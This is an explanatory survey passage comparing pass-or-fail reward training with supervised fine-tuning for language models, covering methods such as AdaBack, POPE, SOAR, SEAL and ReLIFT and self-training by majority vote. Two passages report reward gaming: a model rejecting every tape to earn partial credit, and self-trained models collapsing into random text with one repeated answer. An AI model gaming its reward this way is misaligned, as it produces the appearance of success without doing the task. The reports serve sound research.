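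The checker runs each program on a set of tapes. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model learned nothing when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the model improved for about 100 updates and then stalled, with fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its programs fully correct. This is probably because a model can earn part of the reward without solving the puzzle. For example, if half the tapes should be rejected, a program that rejects every tape passes half the tests.

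The researchers therefore used partial credit only as a warm-up, then switched to pass-or-fail reward. For about 450 updates, fewer than 1% of the model's programs passed every test. Then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

The model probably solved some puzzles during the long flat stretch. Each update used 16 attempts at each of 48 puzzles, so 450 updates involved about 346,000 attempts. Even a 0.1% success rate would have given the model about 350 successes to learn from. The warm-up seems to have raised the success rate from practically zero to a low level that training with pass-or-fail reward could then improve.

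The researchers call the jump "grokking", a term for when a network suddenly begins to generalize long after memorizing its training data. The comparison is loose, because here success came late even on the training puzzles. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model showed the same pattern on HAS. Reusing earlier successes and showing the model its failed tests both made the jump happen sooner, but reusing successes slowed later improvement and showing failed tests made training less stable.

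A warm-up doesn't always work. On a harder family of *Manufactoria* puzzles, partial credit rose slightly and then stalled, and no program passed all its tests.

Easier puzzles could replace the warm-up on HAS, but, as with the graphs, only if they exercised a skill that the harder problems required. The researchers trained the model on some basic puzzles, then on one of two families of similar difficulty, and finally on HAS. The model trained on the first family, which involved recognizing patterns in the tape, went on to master HAS. The model trained on the second, which treated the colors as binary digits and involved comparing numbers, made little progress on HAS.

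This is some of the best evidence that reward can teach a model to do something it couldn't do before. The language was new, and the model went from no successes to near-perfect performance without seeing a solution to any HAS puzzle. But the prompt explained the language and gave an example program. Solving the puzzles also resembles designing finite-state machines, simple devices that read symbols one at a time and are a standard topic in computer science. The researchers argue that the puzzles need unusual strategies because the language has so few operations. Still, the model may have learned to express a familiar idea in an unfamiliar notation, which would be a weaker form of learning something new.

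The tests of transfer to new variants used a different task, writing programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons. The starting model could already solve some of the basic problems, so these results do not show a skill being learned from zero. The researchers gave pass-or-fail rewards on 6,000 basic problems, each with a single complication such as gravity or a rotating container.

| New problems | Success rate after training |
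|---|---|
| Basic | 70–85% |
| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Below 10% |
| Several combinations of two complications | 60–70% |
| Special starting conditions that make the motion repeat exactly | Near zero |

The model therefore learned more than the problems it practiced on, but its gains shrank steadily as the containers got tighter and the balls got faster.

### The first steps of a solution

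Amani and colleagues' method, AdaBack, automates the backward procedure from the ten-step example. For each training problem, it reveals part of a written solution and has the model complete it several times. If the average reward reaches a threshold, usually 0.5, the method reveals less of the solution next time, and otherwise it reveals more. One time in ten it reveals nothing, so the model also trains under test conditions.

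The first experiment used a task that closely matches the arithmetic. The model receives 16 bits and must write 16 pairs of bits. The first bit of each pair can be anything. The second must be 1 if there is an odd number of 1s among three bits: the corresponding input bit, the free bit just written and the second bit of the previous pair. Otherwise, it must be 0. Random guessing would get each pair right half the time and the whole answer right once in 65,536 attempts.

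After supervised fine-tuning on 1,024 worked examples, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned nothing from ordinary reward training beyond the format of an answer. With AdaBack instead, which starts from partial solutions, the model learned the task in fewer than 700 updates. An earlier method that also starts from partial solutions, but mixes all the starting points together, reached a reward of only 0.8 after more than 16,000 updates.

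The worked examples alone were not enough because each one shows only one value of every free bit. According to Amani and colleagues, theory suggests that 1,024 examples are too few for a network of fixed size to learn which three bits determine each result. When the model finishes a nearly complete solution itself, it can try both values of the free bit and learn from the pass-or-fail reward that the second bit must change too, which the worked examples did not show.

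AdaBack's advantage was less dramatic on ordinary mathematics. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after each kind of training.

| Test | Reward alone | SFT, then reward | AdaBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 63.7% | 72.7% | 73.3% |
| GSM8K with numbers in base 7 | 4.9% | 45.4% | 43.9% |
| Pairs of GSM8K problems | 0% | 42.7% | 49.2% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 15.0% | 17.7% | 19.1% |

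AdaBack did much better than training on reward alone on most of these tests, but reward-only training does not use the written solutions. AdaBack's lead over SFT followed by reward training, which does use them, was usually small.

The model scored zero on pairs of problems after training directly on them, but it solved 63.7% of single problems after reward training on those, so the zero doesn't show that it couldn't learn the mathematics. If it solved the two halves of a pair independently at that rate, it would get both right about 41% of the time. Training directly on pairs probably failed because the starting model almost never got both right, and a pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for solving only one.

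AdaBack's advantage depends on successes being hard to find, so it also gave no benefit when models quickly mastered the training problems without it, as a small Qwen model did on GSM8K.

Qu and colleagues chose problems for that difficulty. Their method, POPE, finds the shortest opening of a known solution from which the starting model succeeds at least once. If no opening works, it uses a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. It then trains the model on equal numbers of problems with and without their openings. Unlike AdaBack, it doesn't shorten the openings as the model improves. The model trains only on its own continuation, not on the text of the opening.

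The table compares several ways of training on the 256 hard problems. The last column is accuracy on the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT), which was not part of the training.

| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | HMMT, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Reward alone | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Reward with openings (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
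| SFT on full solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |

Reward alone did surprisingly well on problems that the model had failed 128 times, accounting for about 13 of the 15 points that POPE gained at pass@1. On fresh attempts, the starting model solved these problems about once in 175 tries (first row), so its earlier failures were partly bad luck. With thousands of attempts during training, it could find successes without help.

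The openings had a larger effect on how many problems the model could solve at all, adding almost 10 points at pass@16. They also largely prevented the harm from easier problems. With 1,000 easier problems in the training set, pass@1 on the hard problems was 14.0% with openings and 2.2% without. The gain on HMMT is the best evidence of a general improvement, since the other scores are for problems used in training.

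SFT on the full solutions did worse than training on reward alone on every measure and made the model less accurate on HMMT than it had been before training. Qu and colleagues think this is because human solutions follow a very different style of reasoning, and imitating them disrupts the model's own.

Qu and colleagues suggest that practice with an opening helps a model solve problems without one because the model often goes back over the opening as it reasons, and so learns to succeed from points closer to the original problem. Without the opening, it then has to reach only one of those points. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. With this instruction, it solved more problems when it had the opening but fewer when it didn't, as their explanation predicts.

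The researchers acknowledge that the opening of a solution may not be enough if the model lacks knowledge that the rest requires. In that case, the model may need to train on the solution itself.

### Problems that a model writes for itself

The methods so far depend on people to provide easier problems, tests or solutions. In *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model could write its own easier problems. A model that can't solve a difficult calculus problem may still be able to write simple chain rule exercises, and practicing those might help it solve the difficult problem.

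The SOAR method begins with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher writes questions and answers without seeing the hard problems. The student trains on a small set of these questions for a few reinforcement learning updates, then attempts a sample of the hard problems. The teacher's reward is the change in the student's performance. Nobody checks whether the teacher's answers are correct. Once the teacher's rewards have been high enough for several rounds, an improved student becomes the new baseline, and the teacher must find questions that help it further.

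Sundaram and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and mathematics problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. They then trained students on these problems together with the teacher's most useful questions. Compared with training on the hard problems alone, this roughly doubled pass@32 on problems from the MATH collection, raising it by 9.3 points. On another collection, HARP, it raised pass@32 by 4.2 points, or about 50%.

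Several controls help to explain the gain:

- Making more attempts at each hard problem during ordinary training did not reproduce it, so it wasn't simply a result of extra computation.
- The trained teacher was no better than the starting model at solving the hard problems. Writing useful exercises seems to be a separate ability.
- Questions from an untrained teacher sometimes helped as well, but much less reliably. The starting model could therefore already write useful questions, and training made it do so more consistently.
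- Some teachers instead earned rewards for questions that the student solved about half the time, which is where a verdict carries the most information. Their questions helped less. These teachers lost about 70% of the variety in their questions, and some of their students got worse.

Only 33% of the most useful questions had correct answers, although 63% were well posed. The teachers rewarded for medium difficulty gave correct answers 55% of the time, yet their students did worse. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that variety and relevance matter more than correctness for a model that is stuck. Part of the gain may have come from better working habits, as in the experiments where random rewards improved some models, since wrong answers seem unlikely to have taught much new mathematics.

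Whether SOAR took the model beyond what it knew depends on what counts as knowing, because the model could already produce some of the complete answers. It had failed 128 times on every MATH problem, but when Sundaram and colleagues sampled it again before SOAR training, its pass@32 was about 8%. If all the problems were equally hard, that would mean one success in about 384 attempts, and a model with that success rate would fail 128 times in a row 72% of the time. Sundaram and colleagues interpret SOAR as reaching "latent knowledge" that normal training can't access.

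SOAR is still a striking case of self-improvement, because the only outside information was how well students did on the hard problems. People supplied those problems and their final answers, but no easier exercises, solutions or credit for partial progress. The method helped the model reach some of its own rare successes that direct training had missed. It takes a lot of computation, since it has to train students repeatedly to calculate the teacher's rewards. The reported gains also imply that even the best students still failed to solve about four in five of the hard MATH problems in 32 attempts.

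## Pass-or-fail reward and worked examples compared directly

Results on worked examples are mixed so far. Qu and colleagues found that training a model on human solutions made it less accurate on a mathematics tournament. But Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its starting model, however many attempts they were allowed. These studies used different models, problems and sources of solutions, so they can't show which kind of training works better, or when.

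A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same starting model and the same problems, with equal computation or equal data. It would also score training tasks, held-out tasks and the model's earlier abilities separately, because a method can raise one score while lowering another. The source of the worked examples also matters because solutions from a stronger model contain knowledge that a checker's verdicts do not.

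Few studies meet all of these conditions. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) come closest on computation in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where they gave two methods the same amount of it, starting from the same checkpoint. In *Learning What Reinforcement Learning Can't*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2025) instead gave each method the same number of updates, which does not equalize computation because reward training has to generate the attempts first. They sorted the test questions by how often the starting model had solved them, so their results show losses as well as gains. The other direct comparisons below use the same starting model and training problems for each method and include held-out tests, which is enough to learn something from a large difference between the methods but not from a small one.

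### Recalling stored facts

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, compared three training methods on factual questions, which need little reasoning. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. In reward training, an answer earned 1 if a larger language model judged it correct and 0 if not. SFT trained the models on the correct answers to the same questions. Rejection fine-tuning repeatedly trained each model on its own correct answers.

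The researchers removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training set. The table shows accuracy averaged across the three models.

| Test | Before training | SFT | Rejection fine-tuning | Pass-or-fail reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9% | 57.3% | 59.5% | 65.2% |
| Natural Questions | 24.8% | 26.2% | 29.7% | 39.1% |
| PopQA | 20.5% | 25.8% | 24.9% | 27.1% |
| SimpleQA | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% | 4.3% |

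Reward training did much better than SFT on two of the tests. On PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, SFT achieved most of the gain that reward training did. Reward training also added about 15 points on Natural Questions for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the effect isn't confined to small models.

This comparison tests how well training on some facts improves recall of others. SFT would have an obvious advantage if the test covered the facts in its training examples. Yang and colleagues found that SFT quickly fitted the training answers but mostly failed to improve the model's recall of facts that the examples did not mention.

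Reward training seems to have sharpened the models' recall of facts that they had already stored but failed to produce when asked. Before training, Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers to each question. Among questions that a model had got wrong when it chose the most likely token at every step, training fixed about 52% of those whose correct answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, but only 6% to 13% of those whose correct answer had never appeared. With one or two attempts, the trained models often solved as many questions as the starting models did with 16 or 32, and the gap between them had narrowed greatly when both had 256 attempts.

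The hardest questions were nevertheless the most useful for training. Yang and colleagues trained models on question sets of equal size but different difficulty and measured how much of the full improvement each set produced. Questions that a model had never answered correctly in 128 samples produced 83% on average, compared with 70% for questions of middling difficulty and 31% for easy ones. During training, the models did find correct answers to some of the hardest questions, and reward then made those answers more common.

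The models learned most from the hardest questions, yet they learned nothing from SimpleQA, the hardest set. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure on SimpleQA to the models' low starting accuracy, which left too few rewards to learn from. This is probably only part of the explanation, because SFT does not depend on the model's own successes and it failed on SimpleQA too. The models may not have stored most of the answers, in which case no training on other facts could have helped them.

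In *Helping Language Models Reason to Remember the Knowledge They Already Have*, Columbia University researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on TriviaQA and let it reason before answering. An answer earned half credit if it contained the right response among other text, so the reward was not strictly pass-or-fail. For comparison, they used SFT on the starting model's own correct reasoning, so neither method had access to a stronger model's knowledge.

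| Test | Before training | SFT on own reasoning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.1% | 63.8% | 70.0% |
| Natural Questions | 30.7% | 31.5% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 25.5% | 26.0% | 27.6% |
| SimpleQA | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.1% |

For these scores, another language model picked out the best answer from each response. When the researchers instead required the whole response to match the stored answer, training raised the TriviaQA score from 36.5% to 63.6%, but much of that gain must have come from learning to answer briefly. Better recall did not always involve better reasoning. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the starting model reasoned its way to "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model answered "Rudyard Kipling" almost at once.

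Two differences could explain why reward training did better here. It kept drawing new attempts from the improving model, and it also lowered the probability of wrong answers. Rejection fine-tuning, as Yang and colleagues used it, also drew new attempts from the improving model but did not lower the probability of wrong answers. It gained about a third as much as reward training on Natural Questions, so learning from wrong answers probably matters a great deal.

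### Learning facts from a supplied text

If a model has never stored a fact, reward can teach it only after a lucky guess. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, supplied the facts in a text instead, and used reward to improve the way the model rewrote that text for its own training. Their method, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes several statements that follow from it. It does this five times, producing five sets of statements.
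2. For each set, the researchers train a separate copy of the model on the passage and the statements by SFT.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The set whose copy scores highest earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.
5. The original model trains on the winning sets, which makes it more likely to write similar statements about other passages.

Zweiger and colleagues applied two rounds of this to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, with 50 passages per round. They then tested the model on new passages, either one at a time or 200 together.

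| Text used for SFT | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the starting model's statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and statements after reward training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone was almost useless, even though the model could answer such questions when given the passage. SFT can therefore fail to teach a fact stated plainly in its training text. The form of the text matters, perhaps because stating the same fact several times connects it with more of the ways someone might ask about it.

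The table also shows how much reward training contributed. For single passages, it accounted for 7.3 of the 14.3 points of accuracy gained by the whole method. With 200 passages, it accounted for 2.8 of 11.1 points. In both cases the facts came from the passages and entered the weights through SFT, while reward training only improved the study material the model wrote.

The method requires a lot of computation, because scoring each set of statements means training and testing a copy of the model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. The training passages also need questions with known answers. When Zweiger and colleagues updated a model on one passage after another, its accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined. A model that kept learning this way would slowly lose old facts as it gained new ones.

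### Changing the rules after training

Unlike a fact that answers one question, a rule can apply to cases that never appeared in training. Chu and colleagues tested whether models learned such rules. In one task, a model sees four playing cards and must combine their values into an equation that equals 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions, such as northeast, and then had to use relative ones, such as slightly right. Both tasks had text and image versions.

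The experiments used a Llama model with 11 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy under the new rules, per equation in the card task and per step in the street task.

| Task under the new rule | Shared starting point | SFT | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

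The gains from reward were modest, especially with cards, and the losses from SFT were more striking. The starting model already chose the correct relative direction 80.8% of the time in the text version of the street task, and SFT on compass directions almost eliminated this ability. So the experiment measures the loss of an existing skill as well as the failure to learn a general one. Chu and colleagues also tried reward training from a checkpoint that had received too much SFT, but it could not restore performance under the new rule because the model kept applying the old one.

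Training with reward also did better than SFT when only the appearance of the task changed. On images of cards in a color not used in training, reward raised accuracy from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%.

All the training examples here followed a single rule, which weakens the support for the claim in the paper's title that SFT memorizes. A model can fit such examples perfectly while ignoring the part of the prompt that states the rule. Examples that followed several rules might have taught it to use that part. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the difference in generalization partly to data, and proposes closing the gap by filtering the SFT examples. It also notes that in relatively small models, SFT on a stronger model's solutions can produce better reasoning than reward training does.

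The reward runs also depended on SFT. Chu and colleagues gave the model some SFT before comparing the methods. When they left it out in the text version of the card task, every reward run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the checker could not extract an answer.

### From invented worlds to real questions

In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested transfer across a wider gap by training small models on computer-generated questions about fictional people and situations, then evaluating them on real questions that require combining information from several paragraphs. In one kind of training question, the model had to name the nephew of a friend of whoever has a certain hobby. The training contained no facts about the real world, and the test prompts included all the information needed, so the models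 could improve without getting better at recalling facts.

The comparison with SFT used artificial arithmetic problems, for which a program could write out the solutions. The reward depended only on the final answer. The HotpotQA scores measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and test | Before training | SFT | Reward |
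|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, new arithmetic problems | 2.4% | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, HotpotQA | 35.7 | 40.0 | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, new arithmetic problems | 13.5% | 77.4% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, HotpotQA | 59.4 | 57.6 | 66.6 |

The smaller model learned more arithmetic from SFT than from training with reward, but its answers to real questions improved less. Kabra and colleagues conclude that SFT failed to teach the general skill of putting pieces of information together. The smaller model's HotpotQA score did rise by about 4 points after SFT, but each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

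Most of the larger model's 7-point gain from reward on HotpotQA may have come from better formatting. In a separate experiment, Kabra and colleagues rewarded the models only for putting an answer, right or wrong, inside the correct tags, and the larger model's score rose from 59 to 64. The smaller model's score rose by only 2 points, so its 12-point gain from training on arithmetic is much better evidence that reward taught something transferable.

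### Worked examples as preparation for reward

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that SFT on written reasoning was necessary for generalization. They used SFT to prepare a model for reward training, not as an alternative to it, so their finding does not contradict these results.

Researchers studied reward training under poor conditions. In some runs, the model trained on only eight problems. In others, 70% of the problems had wrong stored answers, or there were no stored answers and the model earned reward for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. In mathematics, Qwen models often coped with having few problems or wrong answers, but Llama models did not. Trained on eight mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model came close to its maximum reward after 55 updates, by which point it had improved by 10.8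 points on the MATH-500 test. A smaller Qwen mathematics model took 302 updates to reach its maximum, and by then had improved by 29.7 points.

Rahman and colleagues think the Llama model was memorizing the answers. According to a language model used as a judge, the Llama model's written reasoning often did not support its correct answers. If memorization was the cause, teaching the model to reason properly beforehand should help. They therefore used SFT to train an earlier version of the same model, from before instruction training, on 43,500 mathematics problems. In one version of the experiment, the examples included the long reasoning that led to each solution, and in the other, only the finished solution.

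Only the examples with reasoning led to substantial improvement during later reward training with eight problems or majority voting. When most of the stored answers were wrong, even these examples helped only if the model had first trained on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. That extra text improved the results in all three conditions, but it could not replace the written reasoning. The examples with reasoning contained nearly four times as many tokens as the others, so they differed in quantity as well as content. The experiment also tested only one small model, so it is limited evidence that either the reasoning or the extra text is necessary in general.

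These findings are compatible with the earlier ones because SFT had a different role in each study. Chu and colleagues used it as the last stage of training, with examples that followed one rule, and it displaced abilities that the model already had. The Qwen3 models that Kabra and colleagues used had already been trained extensively in reasoning, so they probably learned little about reasoning in general from solutions written by a simple program. The Llama model lacked good habits of reasoning, so examples could supply habits that reward then strengthened. Likewise, in several of the experiments on composition, reward training succeeded only after a model had seen a few examples of combined steps.

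High accuracy straight after SFT may therefore be a poor sign that a model is well prepared for reward training. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* by training hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters. They varied the SFT examples and how many times each model trained on them, then gave every model reward training in mathematics.

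Higher accuracy after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often did not lead to higher accuracy after reward training. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's accuracy after SFT kept improving through four passes over the same examples, but its accuracy after reward training stopped improving after two. SFT greatly raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at first, but after reward training the model was less accurate than it would have been without SFT. Training on only the shortest solutions also raised accuracy quickly but led to worse final results than training on a random selection.

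For example, suppose one model always solves 40 of 100 problems and never solves the other 60, while a second model solves each problem in 40% of its attempts. Both have an accuracy of 40%, but pass@64 is 40% for the first model and almost 100% for the second. Reward training can therefore build on successes on many more problems with the second model.

Kang and colleagues found that pass@64 was a better predictor of final accuracy. They compared models trained on different selections of examples and measured how closely each predictor's ranking of the models matched their ranking by final accuracy, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

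| Predictor, measured after SFT | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Mistral, 12 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Pass@64 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Among models given different amounts of training, another good predictor of later gains from reward was the probability a model gave to worked solutions it had not trained on. Too many passes over the same examples lowered this probability even while accuracy was still rising, and those models later gained less.

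These results support the theory that coverage determines what reward training can achieve, at least for mathematics and GRPO. They also imply that developers who choose an SFT model by its accuracy alone may choose the wrong one. This is a practical risk because, according to Kang and colleagues, companies often assign SFT and reward training to separate teams, each with its own targets.

### Worked examples only for the hardest questions

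Ma and colleagues compared the methods question by question. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model by SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 and another by pass-or-fail reward. They divided 1,000 test questions into four groups by how many of the starting model's eight attempts at each question were correct.

Reward training did better on questions that the starting model had usually or sometimes solved. SFT did better on those the starting model had failed all eight times, but also made the model fail some questions it had previously solved. Ma and colleagues describe the hardest group as beyond the starting model's capabilities, but eight attempts are too few to establish this. The result still shows that worked examples helped most where the model rarely succeeded on its own. Some of that help must have come from DeepSeek-R1's knowledge, which the model trained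 by reward did not have access to.

Their method, ReLIFT, combines the two kinds of training:

1. The model makes several attempts at each question and learns from the results by GRPO.
2. If all its attempts at a question fail, the method obtains a worked solution from a stronger model or a person and checks that the final answer is correct.
3. It stores these solutions until there are enough for a full batch.
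4. The model then receives a single SFT update on that batch, with an added term that discourages it from becoming too certain of its next token.
5. Training returns to GRPO.

This method uses worked examples only for questions the model fails on every attempt, from which GRPO learns nothing. As the model improves, there are fewer such questions and so fewer worked examples, which gives SFT less opportunity to damage skills the model already has.

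ReLIFT reached an average accuracy of 52.6% on five mathematics tests and one general test, 6.7 points above earlier methods based on reward. It used 8,640 worked solutions, less than a fifth of the roughly 46,000 available. Ma and colleagues also trained the model with SFT on 8,640 solutions and then with GRPO on the full set of problems. ReLIFT did better than this too, so its advantage must depend on which questions the solutions cover, when the model sees them, or both.

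### Feedback in words

Feedback can contain more information than a pass-or-fail result without giving away the solution. For example, a failed program may produce an error message, and a person or another model may point out a mistake in a proof.

Chu and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence that this helps. Their checker returned a short message along with the reward, and the model could read the message and try again. They repeated the text version of the card task with different limits on the number of rounds, keeping the total computation the same. Reward training raised accuracy under the new rule by 0.48 points with one round, 2.15 with three, 2.99 with five, and 5.99 with ten.

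Since one round is the closest to ordinary pass-or-fail reward, the study is weak evidence that such reward alone helps a model adapt to new rules. More rounds gave the model both more messages and more chances to correct itself, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the messages.

Hübotter and colleagues use messages to change the probabilities of individual tokens. Suppose a model writes a program to calculate an average, and the program crashes on an empty list because it divides by zero. The method, called self-distillation, then has three steps:

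1. The software adds the error message to the model's prompt.
2. With its weights unchanged, the model assigns new probabilities to the tokens of the failed program. At the point where the program should have checked for an empty list, the token it actually wrote may now look much less likely.
3. Training adjusts the weights so that the model's probabilities without the message move closer to those it gave with the message.

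Unlike GRPO, self-distillation can learn from a single failure and concentrate the correction on the faulty part. Like SFT, it provides a target for every token, but it trains on the model's own text, and nobody has to write a solution.

The method depends on how well the model can use the message. If the model cannot connect the error with its cause, its probabilities will barely change, or will change in the wrong places. But a message can also contain something the model did not know, such as the correct name of a function in an unfamiliar library. A model trained only on verdicts would have to guess that name.

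## When the model judges or corrects its own work

The error messages in self-distillation come from outside the model, as do the verdicts in ordinary reward training. But many questions have no stored answer and no program that can check one. For those questions, a model can learn only from its own judgement of its attempts, which helps only if it is better at judging answers than at producing them.

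### The gap between checking and producing

Checking a Sudoku solution is faster than finding one. If a model has a similar advantage in checking answers on some task, it can write many answers, keep those it judges correct and train on them. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures this advantage as the accuracy of the kept answers minus the accuracy of all the answers, and calls it the generation-verification gap.

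Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 40% of attempts, then judges its own answers, accepting 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. From every 100 answers, it keeps 32 correct and 18 wrong. The kept answers are 64% correct, 24 points higher than the full set. If the model accepted wrong answers at the same rate as correct ones, the kept answers would still be 40% correct.

Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each of several thousand mathematics problems and judge each answer once. They measured the gap in accuracy between the answers a model rated highly and all its answers. The weakest models, including two with 0.5 billion parameters, solved some problems but had a gap of zero or less under nearly every method of judging. Medium and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasoning before giving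 a verdict. Most models gained nothing on tasks that depended on retrieving information. This makes sense, because a model that lacks a fact, such as who wrote a book, will also struggle to check a guess.

The gap also shrank to about zero within a few rounds when Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of judging and training. It shrank at a similar rate in weaker and stronger models, and the answers became less varied.

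### Majority vote as a checker

A model can also label its own answers as correct or incorrect without reviewing them. It attempts a problem many times, and the software treats the most common final answer as correct. This works when correct attempts reach the same answer and wrong attempts reach many different ones.

Majority voting fails when the wrong attempts agree. Suppose 6 of 10 attempts give the same wrong answer, 3 give the right answer and 1 gives something else. Under GRPO with majority voting, each of the six scores +0.82 and each of the other four scores −1.22, so training makes the wrong answer more likely and the right answer less likely. With a true checker, the three right attempts would have scored +1.53 and the rest −0.65. Drawing more attempts makes the wrong answer more certain to win the vote. If the winning answer never changed, the ideal formula with 1/β = 5 would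 raise the wrong answer's share from 60% to over 99% and cut the right answer's share from 30% to about 0.3%.

When the most common answer is correct, majority voting gives every attempt the same reward that a true checker would. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, find that rewarding agreement and rewarding confidence both strengthen the preferences the model started with. Such rewards therefore help if the model is more confident in its correct answers and do harm if it isn't.

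This analysis treats each problem separately, although the model uses the same weights for all of them. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that in models with up to 4 billion parameters, a problem's own attempts accounted for less than 1% of the change an update made to the model's answers to it. The rest came from other problems in the batch. In the first batch for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the majority answer was wrong for 76 problems. The researchers estimated that the update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of these.

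Wrong votes did little damage because they pushed the weights in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out. Wilson and colleagues tested this by reversing some of the true verdicts and comparing the resulting update with the update from the unaltered verdicts, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Reversing 20% of the verdicts at random left the score at about 1. Reversing 20% according to a single rule, which favored short wrong answers over long correct ones, reduced it to 0.29.

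They then trained the 4-billion-parameter model for 20 updates. Of 66 difficult held-out problems where the majority answer was wrong at the start, 13 ended with a correct majority, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Training on true answers still worked better, raising the accuracy of a 64-attempt vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 84.5%, while training on votes raised it to 77.2%. Similar individual updates therefore don't guarantee a similar final result, and these runs were too short to show what happens when training on votes continues.

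### Early gains and collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) ran such training for longer. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model on the majority answer among its 32 attempts at each problem, then tested it on separate competition problems. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before training. On two of the three training sets, its peak accuracy matched that of a model trained on the correct answers.

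On the third set, of about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 updates and then fell sharply, while the model's reward for agreeing with itself suddenly rose. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question. If all 32 attempts at a question give the same answer, all 32 earn full reward, whatever the question is. When Shafayat and colleagues trained longer on a second set, training collapsed in the same way.

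Stopping early preserves the gains, and Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop. This would work well, but it brings back some of the outside checking that the method was supposed to replace.

He and colleagues found the same rise and fall with every reward for agreement or confidence that they tried. The timing depended mainly on the starting model, and changing the training settings did not prevent the collapse. Training on small datasets avoided the collapse, even when all the initial votes were wrong. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) also reports that rewarding confidence helps at first but later risks reinforcing incorrect programs.

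Collapse can also occur with an outside checker. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming problems, using a pass-or-fail reward from a program that graded its code. Accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in 50 updates, then fell almost to zero by update 200. That was a single run, but sequences of shorter runs showed the same pattern across several random seeds and in a 3-billion-parameter model.

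Those runs used REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. Switching to GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy at the end of ten successive runs from 11.8% to 20.7%, but accuracy still fell about 17 points from its peak within each run. Lin thinks continued training narrows the model to brittle patterns that happen to earn reward.

A collapse alone therefore does not prove that self-judging was at fault. In the experiment by Shafayat and colleagues, however, training on true answers kept improving the model under the same conditions, so the vote probably caused the collapse. Training with an outside checker can avoid collapse, as in the DeepSeek run, which continued for 10,400 updates and ended with much higher accuracy.

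### Easy and hard logic puzzles

In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) had models read and judge their own answers instead of counting votes. They used Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the model must work out from what people say who is a knight, who always tells the truth, and who is a knave, who always lies. A puzzle with two people has 4 possible answers, and one with eight has 256.

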